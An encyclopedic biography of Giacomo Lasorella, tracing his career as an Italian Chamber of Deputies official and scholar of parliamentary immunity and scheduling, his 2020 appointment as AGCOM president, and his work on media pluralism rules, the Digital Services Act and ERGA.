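# Giacomo Lasorella: from the Italian Chamber of Deputies to the presidency of AGCOM

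## Legal training and career at the Chamber of Deputies, 1987 to 2020

Giacomo Lasorella, born in Potenza in 1964, is an Italian lawyer and parliamentary official. Since 2 October 2020 he has been president of AGCOM (Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni), Italy's independent regulator for telecommunications, media, postal services and, more recently, online platforms. Before that, he worked for almost 32 years as an official of the Chamber of Deputies (Camera dei deputati), the lower house of the Italian parliament.

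The Chamber's permanent staff are parliament's own civil servants. They enter by public competition, stay when the majority changes and answer to a secretary-general, not to a party. Deputies take the decisions, while the staff prepare the files, advise on what the rules allow, write the record of the sittings and keep the figures. For example, two of the Chamber's departments and its Rules Office compiled the data at the end of its report on how the 1997 procedural reform had worked. Political aides, by contrast, owe their jobs to a deputy, a party group or a minister, and usually leave when that person does. Permanent officials have to be able to give every president of the Chamber the same advice on the rules, such as whether an amendment is out of order, whichever side the president comes from.

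Most of the dates below come from two official CVs, AGCOM's *Curriculum vitae* and the one the Camera dei deputati published when Lasorella was deputy secretary-general. Both are his own account of his career. They agree well, but there is one small discrepancy in the Chamber's records. A three-week study visit to the United States, at the State Department's invitation, is dated September 2011 in that Chamber CV and September 2002 in the later version from the Camera dei deputati (2020).

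Lasorella took his law degree at La Sapienza university in Rome on 14 May 1987, with full marks and honours. His civil law thesis covered standard contract terms (clauses that a company drafts once and every customer signs) and consumer protection in Italy and France. He did his legal traineeship at a firm in Potenza and spent some time at another in Rome. He then won a place in the competition for parliamentary counsellors, the Chamber's senior career grade, and started work on 1 December 1988. He qualified as a lawyer in December 1990. On 16 July 1993 he took a second degree, in political science, with a thesis on parliamentary immunity, a subject he was by then also dealing with daily at work.

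### The posts

He began with three months in the service that writes up the sittings. In March 1989 he moved to the committee secretariats, which organise hearings, track amendments and advise committee chairs on procedure. He worked first for the committee on transport, post and telecommunications and then for the justice committee. His short time with the transport committee was his first professional contact with the communications sector, which he would later regulate. Between May 1991 and July 1992 he held two administrative posts, one in security and building management and one in the office that assists deputies with information and paperwork.

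Lasorella's first long posting began on 24 July 1992, when he became secretary of the Giunta per le autorizzazioni a procedere, the committee of deputies that examined prosecutors' requests to put a member of the Chamber on trial. He stayed in that field until June 2000. For part of this period he also worked with the Chamber's legal office and was therefore on the Rome bar's special list for lawyers employed by the Chamber.

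From July 2000 to January 2002, Lasorella ran the office for inquiry and oversight committees. Italian inquiry committees investigate matters of public interest with powers close to those of a magistrate, while oversight committees monitor particular public bodies. He coordinated the secretariats of several, including the Antimafia committee and the committee that oversees Rai, the public broadcaster, which he would deal with again at AGCOM. He directly ran the secretariat of the inquiry into the 1998 Cermis disaster, in which a low-flying American military aircraft cut the cable of a ski lift in the Dolomites and killed 20 people.

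In January 2002 he took over the Rules Office, which advises on the meaning of the Chamber's rules of procedure, and the secretariat of the Committee on Legislation, a body of deputies that gives opinions on how well bills are drafted. On 1 March 2003 he became head of the Assembly Service, the department that supports the Assembly, the plenary sitting of all the deputies. He held the post for more than twelve years, under four presidents of the Chamber. BEREC's *Giacomo Lasorella*, a short biography from the body that brings together Europe's telecommunications regulators, describes his task as helping the president and vice-presidents to conduct the Assembly's work.

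On 6 July 2015 he became deputy secretary-general, responsible for standing in for the secretary-general. He coordinated procedural advice and reporting for the Assembly and the joint sittings of the two houses, the preparation of legislative texts, and the work on deputies' immunities. He was also acting head of the administrative control department for about two years and, from January 2018, acting head of the immunities department, where he had worked for most of the 1990s.

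### Immunity under article 68

Until 1993 article 68 of the Constitution gave members of parliament two protections. The first, which Italian lawyers call *insindacabilità*, still exempts members from all liability, criminal or civil, for the opinions they express and the votes they cast in the exercise of their functions, and this protection continues after they leave parliament. The second, the authorisation to prosecute, required a magistrate to obtain the consent of a member's own chamber before trying the member on any criminal charge. A refusal blocked the case, but only for the life of that parliament.

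In October 1993 parliament abolished the authorisation to prosecute, so magistrates can now try a member without the chamber's consent. They still need that consent to search a member, intercept the member's communications, seize correspondence and, with some exceptions, make an arrest. The text on opinions and votes hardly changed; members cannot be "called to answer" for them, where previously they could not be "prosecuted".

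Neither version of the article settles who decides whether a remark belongs to a member's functions. Lasorella addressed this question in a long 1998 essay, *L'insindacabilità dei parlamentari nella recente evoluzione della prassi delle Camere*, written while he was still secretary to the committee. He starts from a 1988 Constitutional Court judgment that filled the gap with three rules. Each chamber may rule on its own members' opinions. Once it has declared an opinion protected, the courts cannot decide otherwise. But the ruling must not be arbitrary, and a judge who thinks it is may take the chamber to the Constitutional Court.

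Lasorella then follows the chambers' rulings over some thirty years. The first case, in the parliament of 1968 to 1972, concerned a deputy charged with defamation because a newspaper in Syracuse had reprinted, word for word, a question he had asked in parliament. The Chamber sent the papers back and told the judge, in effect, that he should have closed the case himself. For years afterwards the chambers protected only parliamentary acts and their exact reproduction. When a senator published an article that was half minority report and half his own commentary, the Senate protected the report but let the prosecution go ahead over the commentary.

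The Senate loosened this in the parliament of 1983 to 1987, when it began to protect interviews closely connected with a parliamentary act. The Chamber followed in the next parliament and soon went further. It protected a deputy who had insulted a magistrate at a party meeting, reasoning that the insult and his parliamentary work came from the same person. In the following parliament, it protected insulting leaflets that a deputy had handed out before taking his seat. By the mid-1990s, the committee's working rule covered political activity in the broad sense, wherever it took place.

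In his view, deputies used the protection for opinions as a substitute for the abolished authorisation, which they had used to stop trials. He notes that people in the Chamber still called these votes "authorisations to prosecute". He says, bluntly for a serving official, that the Assembly often overturned the committee's proposals on grounds of mere political expediency, above all when the committee wanted to let a case go ahead.

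He is just as critical of the procedure. After a series of government decrees on the subject lapsed in 1996, a case normally reached the Chamber only if the deputy concerned reported it. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that immunity protects the institution and not the individual. There was also no time limit, so a vote could undo years of court proceedings or come too late to matter. To save time, the Chamber tended to schedule cases where the committee unanimously favoured protection, while contested cases waited, some for more than two years.

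Lasorella proposes modest remedies, which he himself calls minimal. The committee's proposal, whichever way it went, would stand without a vote unless a set number of deputies tabled a reasoned alternative. The Chamber had adopted a similar mechanism for authorisations to prosecute a few months before their abolition. The committee could also approve criteria at the start of each parliament and then keep to them. Lasorella was secretary to the committee that these changes would have strengthened, but his argument doesn't depend on that role. He argues that the committee has to give reasons in its reports, while the Assembly can vote yes or no without giving any.

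When Lasorella wrote the essay, the Constitutional Court had been fairly lenient. In 1997 it had upheld the Senate's protection of a senator's very harsh remarks about the head of a humanitarian organisation, but in the same judgment it criticised the chambers' expansive practice and asked for clearer criteria. Lasorella wrote that this could "perhaps" signal a change of course, and that more clashes with the judges might bring one about. Giupponi (2019) dates the change to two years later, when the Court, in judgments 10 and 11 of 2000, began to require a tighter link between what members said and their parliamentary functions, to curb the chambers' excesses.

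### How the Chamber sets its agenda

Lasorella also published repeatedly on the parliamentary timetable. The Chamber plans its plenary work through a programme for the coming months, a calendar for the coming weeks and an order of the day for each sitting. The timetable is negotiated in the conference of group presidents, where the leaders of the party groups meet with the president of the Chamber.

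The 1971 rules required the conference to approve the programme unanimously. In 1997 the Chamber adopted a version of rule 23 under which the programme passes if the group leaders who support it represent at least three quarters of all deputies. The Chamber then had 630 members, so the threshold was 473, far more than a governing majority normally has. Even then, the president must set aside part of the time for subjects chosen by the groups that disagreed, in proportion to their size.

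If the leaders do not reach three quarters, the president of the Chamber draws up the programme. The president must follow the criteria in the rules and include the groups' own proposals, within the shares of time and subjects that the rules reserve. Disagreement therefore no longer stops the planning, and the president's advisers on procedure matter more because the president makes the decision. The formal vote may matter less than the rule suggests. *La programmazione dei lavori parlamentari* (Griglio, 2009) describes a practice in both houses in which the conference often does not vote. Instead, the leaders sound each other out and leave the decision to the president if they are stuck.

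The Chamber of Deputies plans its debates to the minute. In the late 1990s, one of its calendars allowed 3 hours and 10 minutes for a request to prosecute a health minister, which falls under separate rules for ministers rather than article 68. The rapporteur had 15 minutes, the party groups 2 hours, and the mixed group, made up of deputies who belong to no other group, 15 minutes. Another 30 minutes went to members speaking for themselves and 10 to points of order.

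In a 2008 essay cited by Griglio, Lasorella interpreted the 1997 reform as an exchange in which the majority gained more certainty about when its bills would come to a vote, and the opposition gained more certainty of space for its own subjects. He judged that the planning machinery worked well on the whole, but that hostility between the two political blocs of the time was putting growing strain on the wider framework of parliamentary procedure. Griglio found that Lasorella's favourable view of the planning machinery was widely shared, and therefore doubted that the 2009 reform proposals addressed the right problem.

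Griglio reports that in the parliament of 2001 to 2006 the 227 government bills that became law took 114 days on average, and the 51 from members of parliament took 236. Griglio cites Lasorella's essay for the caution that such averages, though they suggest government control of the timetable, do not show how much room for manoeuvre a government really has. Griglio points to the confidence vote, in which a government stakes its survival on a text, as the one instrument left to guarantee its programme.

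He also used this expertise abroad, teaching on courses for parliamentary officials in Armenia (2004) and Montenegro (2008). In October 2016, as part of a twinning project funded by the European Commission, he and a French colleague, Frédéric Taillet, wrote a report for the Tunisian parliament on the tools it needed to plan its plenary and committee work.

### Teaching and the textbook

Lasorella had given occasional university lectures since the 1990s. In 2018 and 2019 he and a former secretary-general of the Senate taught a course on managing legislative assemblies at Luiss, a private university in Rome. From the academic year 2019–20 he was contract professor of parliamentary law at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, a part-time post under a provision that lets universities engage outside experts. The post involved 36 hours of teaching in a three-year degree in administration and international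 relations.

*Il Parlamento* (2023), published when Lasorella was already at AGCOM, brings together most of this work. It is an introduction to parliamentary law in 17 chapters and well over 500 pages. It begins with the reasons for having a parliament, its place in the Constitution and the two-house system. The second chapter covers the electoral and party systems, on which the organisation and working of the two houses depend. Later chapters cover members' status, the groups, the rules, debate and voting, confidence, the timetable, the several kinds of legislative procedure, oversight, inquiries and relations with the European Union. Immunity, one of his earlier subjects, takes up a good part of the third chapter. The timetable, another earlier subject, takes up the whole of the ninth, which includes a section on the certainty "(and uncertainty)" of parliamentary time.

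Piccoli (2026), in *La riforma del Regolamento della Camera dei deputati*, cites the textbook for the history of the failed attempts to overhaul the Chamber's rules between 2013 and 2022. The Chamber has since approved one package of changes in October 2024 and a larger one on 17 February 2026, which takes effect from the next parliament, so parts of the textbook will need revising. The programme of a Luiss School of Government seminar on the reform, *La riforma del regolamento della Camera e lo stato dei regolamenti parlamentari* (2026), lists Lasorella among the speakers for 15 June 2026.

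A short section in the book's chapter on how parliament directs and checks the government covers the opinions that parliamentary committees give on government appointments. By then Lasorella knew the procedure both as a Chamber official and as an appointee, since his own appointment to AGCOM had gone through it in 2020.

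## Appointment as AGCOM president in 2020 and the powers of the office

Parliament created AGCOM with law 249 of 31 July 1997 and made it independent of the government. In June 2020, when both houses were about to elect new members, the Chamber's research service set out the rules in a briefing, *L'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM)* (2020).

The president and four commissioners form the Council. There were eight commissioners until December 2011, when spending cuts halved the number. Two commissioners sit on each of AGCOM's two commissions, and the president sits on both. The commission for infrastructure and networks plans the use of radio frequencies, sets the terms on which telecommunications companies use each other's networks and settles their disputes. The commission for services and products covers service quality, online copyright, the protection of children from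 harmful programmes, audience figures and opinion polls. It also applies the *par condicio*, Italy's rules on equal access to the media for political parties.

The full Council adopts AGCOM's regulations, looks for illegal dominant positions in broadcasting, authorises the sale of broadcasters and tells the government when the law needs updating. Postal services came under AGCOM through the same package of December 2011, after the European Commission objected that Italy had no independent postal regulator. AGCOM later gained a role in enforcing the EU's rules on online platforms.

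The companies that AGCOM regulates fund it, and the state has contributed nothing since 2013. For 2020, telecommunications operators owed 1.30 euros for every thousand euros of revenue, media companies 1.90 and postal operators 1.35. AGCOM expected total income of about 76.6 million euros that year.

AGCOM can demand documents, carry out checks and fine companies that ignore its decisions or withhold information. If a company keeps breaking the rules, AGCOM can suspend its activity for up to six months, as long as users do not lose the service, or propose that the ministry withdraw its concession. It can also order a company to compensate users. The fines can be small. Vincenzo Vita, a former undersecretary for communications and a regular critic of AGCOM, describes one from April 2021 in *Agcom verso Rai e Mediaset due pesi e due misure*. Rai had to pay 15,493.50 euros because advertising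 had filled 16.4% of an hour after midnight, although the limit was 12% with a tolerance of two percentage points.

### The appointment procedure

Parliament elects the four commissioners but not the president. Each house elects two by secret ballot, and each member may write only one name, so a united opposition with more than a third of the votes is sure of a seat. When a commissioner dies or resigns, the same house elects a replacement for the rest of the term.

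The prime minister chooses the president of AGCOM in agreement with the minister for economic development, who in 2020 was responsible for communications. The name then goes to the competent committees of the two houses, which may call the candidate to a hearing. Their opinion is in effect a veto, because the appointment cannot go ahead unless two thirds of each committee's members are in favour. The threshold is based on all members, not just those voting, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Finally, the President of the Republic makes the appointment by decree.

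### From an expired Council to a new one

Lasorella's predecessor was Angelo Marcello Cardani, whose Council took office on 25 July 2012 for seven years. In *Relazione annuale 2019*, Cardani (2019) presented the annual report on 11 July 2019 as the Council's last. Its term ended two weeks later with no successors in place.

The government kept the old Council in office by decree. In September 2019 it extended the members' functions to the end of the year, but only for ordinary business and urgent measures, and a second decree moved the deadline to 31 March 2020. In March 2020, eight months after the Council's term had expired, one of the Covid-19 decrees restored its full powers and extended the members' functions again, until 60 days after the end of the health emergency at the latest.

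Parliament voted in mid-July 2020, after several postponements, and elected Laura Aria, Antonello Giacomelli, Elisa Giomi and Enrico Mandelli. Each house chose two of them. According to 5G Italy's *Laura Aria*, a conference biography, Aria had worked at AGCOM from 2004 to 2018, at one point as acting secretary-general, before moving to a senior post at the economic development ministry.

On 7 August 2020, Giuseppe Conte's cabinet heard of the plan to appoint Lasorella, and the economic development ministry gave its agreement at the same meeting. Both steps are recorded in the preamble to the decree of appointment, which Italy's official journal published as *Nomina del Presidente dell'Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni* (2020). The meeting's business also included an emergency decree to support the economy and a bill to reform the judiciary, according to *La ripartenza dell'Italia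 nella perdurante emergenza sanitaria*, a chronicle of constitutional events (Mandato and Stegher, 2020).

The minister was Stefano Patuanelli, whom Staffetta Quotidiana's *Questa settimana in Parlamento* (2020) lists in that post in September. A year earlier, as a senator, he had signed a bill that Di Nicola, Ricciardi and colleagues (2019) tabled in the Senate to change AGCOM's composition. Liuzzi, Barbuto and colleagues (2018) had already introduced a bill with the same title in the Chamber. The 2020 appointment still followed the existing procedure.

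The committees voted on 9 September. According to his AGCOM CV, Lasorella received all 41 votes in the Chamber and 18 of 19 in the Senate, where the remaining ballot was void. The governing coalition of the Five Star Movement, the Democratic Party and two smaller allies had won a confidence vote in the Chamber in July by 318 to 231, about 58% of the votes. Because committees broadly reflect the strength of the party groups, the coalition could not have reached two thirds of the members without the opposition (the League, Brothers of Italy and Forza Italia).

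President Sergio Mattarella signed separate decrees appointing Lasorella and the four commissioners on 15 September. The Court of Auditors, which checks such acts, registered both on 29 September. The new Council took office on 2 October, the day the official journal published Lasorella's decree. Italy had already voted on 20 and 21 September in regional elections and a referendum on cutting the number of members of parliament. The outgoing Council had therefore been responsible for the *par condicio* during a campaign held fourteen months after its term expired.

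At their first meeting, in Rome, the five members declared that they held no incompatible posts or interests. According to AGCOM (2020), Lasorella spoke of guiding Italy towards a "mature" information society, a task that the pandemic had made more urgent. He added that television, the *par condicio* and Rai's service contract with the state would remain fundamental.

### What the president can do alone

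The president represents AGCOM, calls and chairs its meetings, sets their agenda and sees that its decisions take effect. He also handles relations with the EU institutions, international organisations and other Italian public bodies. These powers do not let him fine a company or adopt a regulation on his own. He has one of the five votes in the Council and one of the three in each commission.

Under AGCOM's rules, the president may propose which commissioners sit on each commission, but the Council decides. It did so on the first day, in *Assegnazione dei componenti dell'Autorità alla Commissione per le infrastrutture e le reti* (2020), assigning Giacomelli and Mandelli to the networks commission and Aria and Giomi to the services and products commission.

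The agendas from that autumn indicate how much goes to the Council. According to AGCOM's *Ordine del giorno* (2020), the 8 October agenda included the fees that mobile operators pay to keep their frequencies, which the Council had to recalculate after court rulings, and complaints about the *par condicio*. The 29 October agenda included fines, formal warnings, opinions for the competition authority, and a university research network's request to use AGCOM's name and logo free of charge.

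The president's influence therefore comes mostly from setting the agenda and from being the only member who sits on both commissions. Lasorella was used to setting agendas from his years working on the Chamber's timetable.

He knew less about the communications sector. The law requires high and recognised professional competence in the field, and the decree states that his CV meets the legal requirements, but his direct experience of the sector before 2020 consisted of two spells of committee work at the Chamber. He mainly brought experience of procedure and of working with all the parties.

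### Term of office and outside work

While in office, members of the Council may not practise a profession, work as consultants, or be directors or employees of any public or private body. They may not hold any other public office, elected or not, represent a political party, or have an interest in a company in the sector. A member who breaks these rules loses their seat. Public employees appointed to the Council do not have to resign from their old jobs, but they leave active service for the whole term. Lasorella's CV still lists him as a Chamber official, marked *fuori ruolo* (off the active staff).

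The restrictions continue after the term ends. Under the rules the research service described in June 2020, former members could not work for communications companies, as employees or consultants, for at least four years.

The term is seven years and cannot be renewed, except for replacements who have served less than three years. Lasorella's appointment decree sets a term of "seven years" without a starting date. In 2012 the Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions, held in a case about the data protection authority that the term runs from the day the members take office. The Chamber's research service applies the same method to AGCOM. By that method, Lasorella's term ends at the beginning of October 2027. He could stay longer if Parliament is late again and the government extends the AGCOM Council's functions, as it did for Cardani.

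### The parties and the choice of names

Italians call the sharing out of public posts among parties *lottizzazione*, literally a division into building plots. Critics had applied the idea to AGCOM long before Lasorella arrived. Ahead of the 2012 election of commissioners, an article in VareseNews (2012) explained that party leaderships choose the names and impose them on members of parliament, whose vote is only a formality. That year, Blitz Quotidiano described a "gentleman agreement" under which the two largest parties, the centre-right People of Freedom and the Democratic Party, would have one seat each, and the League and a centrist alliance would take the other two. The People of Freedom then claimed a second seat at the last minute.

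The houses had opened the process a little. According to Forum Costituzionale (2012), they collected CVs from party groups, associations and citizens and passed them to members, but the press still attacked the procedure. Stefano Quintarelli, who had put himself forward with an online campaign and a petition, received 15 votes in the Chamber, while the two winners received 163 and 148. VareseNews (2012) concluded that the candidates who reflected the political balance in Parliament had prevailed. When one of the winners resigned in 2013, the Chamber again invited CVs, including from self-nominated candidates, and put them on its internal network for all deputies to read.

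Lasorella's move to AGCOM in 2020 had a precedent. Francesco Posteraro, elected as a commissioner in 2012, had also come from the post of deputy secretary-general of the Chamber, though Lasorella came as the government's choice for president. The two had written an encyclopedia entry on parliamentary privileges together in 2000.

Before the vote of July 2020, Vita proposed a more open process in *Autorità, Privacy e Comunicazioni*, in which the parties would publish their shortlists and committees would question the candidates about their plans. After the vote, Vita (2020) complained bitterly in *Privacy e Comunicazioni, i due Garanti chiudono un mandato* that members had voted for names sent round by their group leaders, and that Mediaset, the television company founded by Silvio Berlusconi, did as it pleased with AGCOM. He later wrote that Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, had wanted Aria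 at AGCOM, though he acknowledged that she was an expert.

Lasorella defended Aria in 2021, after Vita criticised a decision, for which she was rapporteur, about a Mediaset channel. In his reply, which appeared in *Canale 20, Giacomo Lasorella contesta Vincenzo Vita che replica*, he pointed out that the Council had approved the decision unanimously and that Parliament had elected Aria with the most votes of the four commissioners. He added that AGCOM draws its legitimacy from Parliament. He also made this point in his July 2021 speech presenting his first annual report (AGCOM, 2021).

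This does not fully answer Vita's complaint that the parties had settled the names before Parliament voted. Vita offers no evidence for his claim about Mediaset's role, but his claim about the group leaders is easier to believe because it matches what the press reported in 2012. Aria's long career at AGCOM doesn't settle the matter, because a party can back a well-qualified candidate.

The case for the procedure is stronger for the president than for the commissioners. A government cannot impose a president on the opposition, and in 2020 not one valid vote went against Lasorella in either committee. He also cannot be reappointed, so he cannot win a second term by pleasing whoever is in power. But the two-thirds rule, which protects against control by one side, does little to stop all sides from agreeing on a set of names in private. If anything, it encourages them to, because nobody can be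 appointed president until they agree. The unanimous vote may reflect respect for an official with no party label, a deal between the parties, or both, and we cannot determine which from the numbers alone.

Vita did not object to the choice of Lasorella, whom he called "esteemed". A few days after the new Council took office, he published a list of demands, *Agcom, agenda per il nuovo Consiglio, Vincenzo Vita fa la lista*, in which he called for a break with the previous Council, led by Cardani. In his view, it had left little behind except a questionable regulation on online copyright that was hard on small offenders but harmless to the big platforms. He also thought it had neglected the *par condicio* and barely used its wide powers against media concentration.

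He wanted the new members to be open about conflicts of interest and to ask Parliament to extend the *par condicio* law of 2000 to social media. He also wanted AGCOM to consider audience size when measuring politicians' airtime, arguing that counting only minutes gives an interview in the middle of the night the same weight as an appearance on the eight o'clock news.

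## First years at AGCOM, 2020 to 2024

On 4 November 2020, a month after taking office, Lasorella gave evidence on lobbying to the Chamber's constitutional affairs committee, which was examining three bills to create a compulsory public register of lobbyists. In his evidence, *Audizione del Presidente dell'Agcom* (2020), he called such rules necessary in a democracy but asked the deputies not to make them too rigid. AGCOM already publishes draft decisions for comment and holds standing talks with companies, and detailed rules could interfere with this.

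He offered AGCOM's own register of communications operators, which then had 15,882 entries, as a model. Publishers have a reason to register because they must be on it to receive public subsidies. He advised keeping a single register and asking only for data that served its purpose. He also thought an independent authority should run it rather than the government, and some of the bills already gave the job to authorities other than AGCOM. He saw a possible role for AGCOM if the rules were widened. The bills covered only direct approaches to decision-makers, and he suggested that lobbyists might also have to declare their press and online campaigns, including those that target users by profile.

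### The opposition's airtime under Draghi

In February 2021 Mario Draghi formed a government that almost every party supported. It won its confidence votes by 535 to 56 in the Chamber and 262 to 40 in the Senate. Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy was the only large party outside the government. On 22 February two of its members of parliament, Daniela Santanchè and Federico Mollicone, wrote to AGCOM.

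Law 28 of 2000 sets strict rules on airtime during election campaigns. At other times AGCOM applies general principles of broadcasting law, assessing news bulletins over a quarter and other programmes over their whole run. It measures how long journalists talk about each party and how long the party's politicians speak. Since 2010 it has given the most weight to the politicians' speaking time. It compares this with the party's strength in parliament and with the time parties of similar size receive.

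Under Draghi, this measure left the opposition with very little airtime. If broadcasters had divided an hour of politicians' speech in proportion to the confidence votes, his opponents would have had less than six minutes based on the Chamber's vote and about eight based on the Senate's. Nearly all the rest would have gone to parties that had run against each other at the last election and were now governing together.

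AGCOM could not simply set a higher quota. In two 2014 judgments, the Council of State had held that a mathematically equal division applies only to political communication programmes, which are reserved for debate between parties. For news outside campaigns, it wanted AGCOM to consider qualitative factors as well, such as the type of programme, the journalist's conduct and openness to different views.

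The AGCOM Council unanimously adopted *Delibera n. 92/21/CONS* on 11 March 2021, with Lasorella as rapporteur. The resolution required national broadcasters to represent the positions of majority and opposition parties fairly, hold real and fair debates between them, and give "adequate prominence" to the parties outside the government. Broadcasters kept editorial freedom over how to do this. AGCOM would consider the size of the parliamentary groups as well as the political agenda, each programme's format, frequency and time slot, the topics, and whether anyone actually presented the opposing view. It reserved the right to act against broadcasters that did not comply.

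On 13 April Lasorella explained the decision to the parliamentary committee that oversees Rai, speaking from home, where he was isolating after Covid cases among AGCOM's staff. He argued in his *Audizione del Presidente dell'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni* (2021) that the opposition in a parliamentary system keeps a check on the government and brings alternatives into the debate, so its positions need particular care when the majority is so large. He added that the parties inside the majority also needed adequate representation, since they disagreed among themselves.

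He told the committee that counting minutes alone could not guarantee pluralism, and that broadcasters had to take responsibility for the context, the time of broadcast and the quality of the debate. He presented the decision as an adjustment of existing practice, open to the committee's views, and said that the reasons for it applied even more strongly to Rai.

The decision's weak point is that it uses the word "adequate" without setting a minimum. A broadcaster could hardly know when it had given the opposition enough, and AGCOM would probably have found a fine hard to defend in court. But the 2014 judgments left little room for a figure, and a guideline may have been the most the Council could manage without a new law. Lasorella ended the hearing by pointing to the need for one. He said the rules of 2000 assumed a contest between two blocs that no longer existed, and that digital media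 urgently needed general rules of their own.

### Requests to change the *par condicio*

The assumption of two blocs was a problem again before the 2022 general election, when AGCOM ruled against a planned one-on-one television debate between Meloni and Enrico Letta, the leader of the Democratic Party. According to AGI's *L'AgCom boccia il duello in televisione tra Letta e Meloni* (2022), AGCOM reasoned that the law does not reduce the election to a contest between two lists or two coalitions, and cited its own earlier decisions.

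Lasorella had touched on the need to update the rules in that summer's annual report. Vita, who had been asking for rules on social media since 2020, thought this was too little. He wrote in *Agcom, tragiche nozze d'argento* that AGCOM could already have sent Parliament a formal request, and that in general it was leaving a Ferrari in the garage. He called Lasorella's speech balanced and shared his worry that parties might exploit personal data and social media in the campaign.

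AGCOM sent a request to the government and Parliament in July 2023. Lasorella had announced it in remarks that the Daily Compass quoted. He said that social networks and new ways of making and watching television had profoundly changed the situation the law was written for, and that real pluralism required new rules. AGCOM had also opened a consultation on applying the *par condicio* to the television sections of online newspapers.

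Because the old law was still in force for the European elections of June 2024, the Council could change only how it measured television airtime. Lasorella described the new method in his speech presenting *Relazione annuale 2024 sull'attività svolta e sui programmi di lavoro* (Lasorella, 2024). AGCOM counted speaking time in current affairs programmes as well as in news bulletins, and weighted each minute by the audience for its time slot. Vita had asked for such a weighting in October 2020. Each week AGCOM checked every national channel and heard the broadcaster's reasons for any imbalance before taking action.

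Lasorella judged the results very positive. Over the whole campaign the Council ordered one broadcaster to restore the balance, which it did, and imposed no fines. No party represented in Parliament complained. This is good evidence that the larger parties found the method tolerable, but not that parties without seats did, and they have the most trouble getting on air. The Council was also less united than in 2021. It adopted the new method and its rulings on particular programmes and televised debates by majority vote.

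None of this extended to social media, where the 2023 request remained unanswered. In the same speech he mentioned AGCOM's April 2024 request that the government reform the limits on concentration in the daily press, which date from 1987 and count only printed copies. He also wanted a single levy to replace the nine contributions that different groups of companies by then paid. Each had its own legal basis and accounts, and he feared that they could turn AGCOM into nine separate authorities.

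### Canale 20

In April 2021 the Council confirmed Mediaset's channel 20 at number 20 on the remote control. Vita saw this as a favour to the company. In his view AGCOM had created a fourth Mediaset network of the same rank as Canale 5, Rete 4 and Italia 1, although the company had only bought a smaller broadcaster's frequencies in 2017. He contrasted this with the Rai advertising fine of the same month.

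Lasorella's reply, which Blitz Quotidiano published with Vita's answer, is mainly factual. Number 20 had belonged to a national channel since 2010, first to Rete Capri and then to Mediaset, which bought that part of the business in 2017 and put its brand on the channel in 2018. Italian law does not distinguish "generalist" from "semi-generalist" channels, so there was no higher rank to award. AGCOM had to revise the numbering because digital television was moving to a new technology. The revised numbering took effect in June 2022 and left the main broadcasters where they were. The draft was open to comment for 30 days, and no operator objected.

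Vita answered that Lasorella had said nothing about the Rai fine. He also asked why AGCOM had merely recorded a technical choice by the ministry when, as guarantor of pluralism, it could have assessed the weight of each channel. He recalled that more than a decade earlier Italy had risked EU proceedings over the balance between the big networks in the switch to digital.

Lasorella's argument about the numbering is stronger than Vita's, because Vita did not dispute his chronology. His reply on pluralism is weaker. The operators' silence is weak evidence, since a decision that leaves the main broadcasters in place gives them no reason to object. It was also up to AGCOM, not Mediaset's competitors, to decide whether Mediaset had too much power.

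### The Digital Services Act

On 15 June 2021 Lasorella went before the Chamber's transport and telecommunications committee, whose secretariat he had worked for in 1989, to discuss two draft EU regulations. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online services must do about illegal content and how they must account for their decisions. Larger services have more duties, and platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create, for example to elections. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power by imposing obligations and bans in advance on "gatekeepers", the few companies that others depend on to reach their customers.

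*Audizione del Presidente dell'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni* (Lasorella, June 2021) supports both drafts, the DSA more warmly. Lasorella's main reason was his concern about the country-of-origin principle, under which an online company answers chiefly to the authorities of the member state where it is established. He thought the principle made sense for traditional broadcasters, whose audience is easy to identify, but distorted the regulation of global platforms. AGCOM had long wanted countries that receive a service to have more say. A regulation would at least impose the same duties in every member state, rather than leaving each to write its own version.

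Lasorella objected that the Digital Services Act (DSA) treated the spread of content like any other trade. He called this an error of perspective, because harm to children or incitement to hatred is much more serious than an opaque commercial contract. He also objected that EU audiovisual law gave video-sharing platforms duties to protect minors and prevent incitement to hatred, but without adequate powers to inspect platforms and punish violations. The DSA included such powers, but on one reading they would not apply to those duties, because the audiovisual law was more specific and would take precedence. He asked the committee to raise the point in its opinion, and the government to give AGCOM stronger powers in the meantime.

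Lasorella found the Digital Markets Act (DMA) too automatic for fast-changing markets. He proposed adding an approach from telecommunications law, in which regulators analyse a market and then choose remedies to fit each company. He also objected to having a committee of government representatives advise the Commission, arguing that governments lacked the independence and technical knowledge of regulators. The final arrangements include a high-level group of regulators' networks, in which AGCOM has taken part.

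Each member state had to choose a Digital Services Coordinator to lead national enforcement of the DSA, and Lasorella told the committee that AGCOM met all the requirements. The government gave AGCOM the role more than two years later, in decree-law 123 of September 2023, which Parliament converted into law 159 that November. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. AGCOM's new powers are limited because the Commission supervises the largest platforms, and the coordinator in the country where a company is established takes the lead on most others.

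By July 2024, according to Lasorella, the role had given AGCOM a seat on the European Board for Digital Services and many rules to write. It was consulting on rules for certifying bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms, recognising "trusted flaggers" (whose reports of illegal content platforms must prioritise), and handling complaints. Under the 2023 decree, AGCOM also had to define how pornographic sites must check that visitors are adults. The Council approved a draft in May 2024 and sent it to the data protection authority for an opinion.

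AGCOM's most visible actions against platforms in those months used other rules. A regulation that implements the audiovisual directive allows it to restrict harmful videos in urgent cases, even when the platform is based in another member state. It opened cases over two social media challenges, the "French scar" and the "Hot Chip challenge". TikTok removed the videos and AGCOM closed its cases against the platform, but it ordered Google to remove videos from YouTube. It also used its rules against incitement to hatred to block a Russia Today documentary about the Donbas on YouTube and Telegram.

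The country-of-origin principle still limited AGCOM's power over platforms. On 30 May 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that some of the burdens AGCOM had placed on them were unlawful under the e-commerce directive of 2000. Lasorella acknowledged that the judgments had made this part of AGCOM's work harder.

### Chairing ERGA

Lasorella also held office in ERGA, the group of European audiovisual regulators. Its members made him vice-chair for 2022, elected him chair unanimously on 1 December 2022 and reappointed him for 2024. Much of the work concerned the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), the regulation on media independence and pluralism that the EU published on 17 April 2024. AGCOM contributed to it through ERGA and in the Italian government's talks on its national position. The EMFA also created the European Board for Media Services, which replaced ERGA in 2025.

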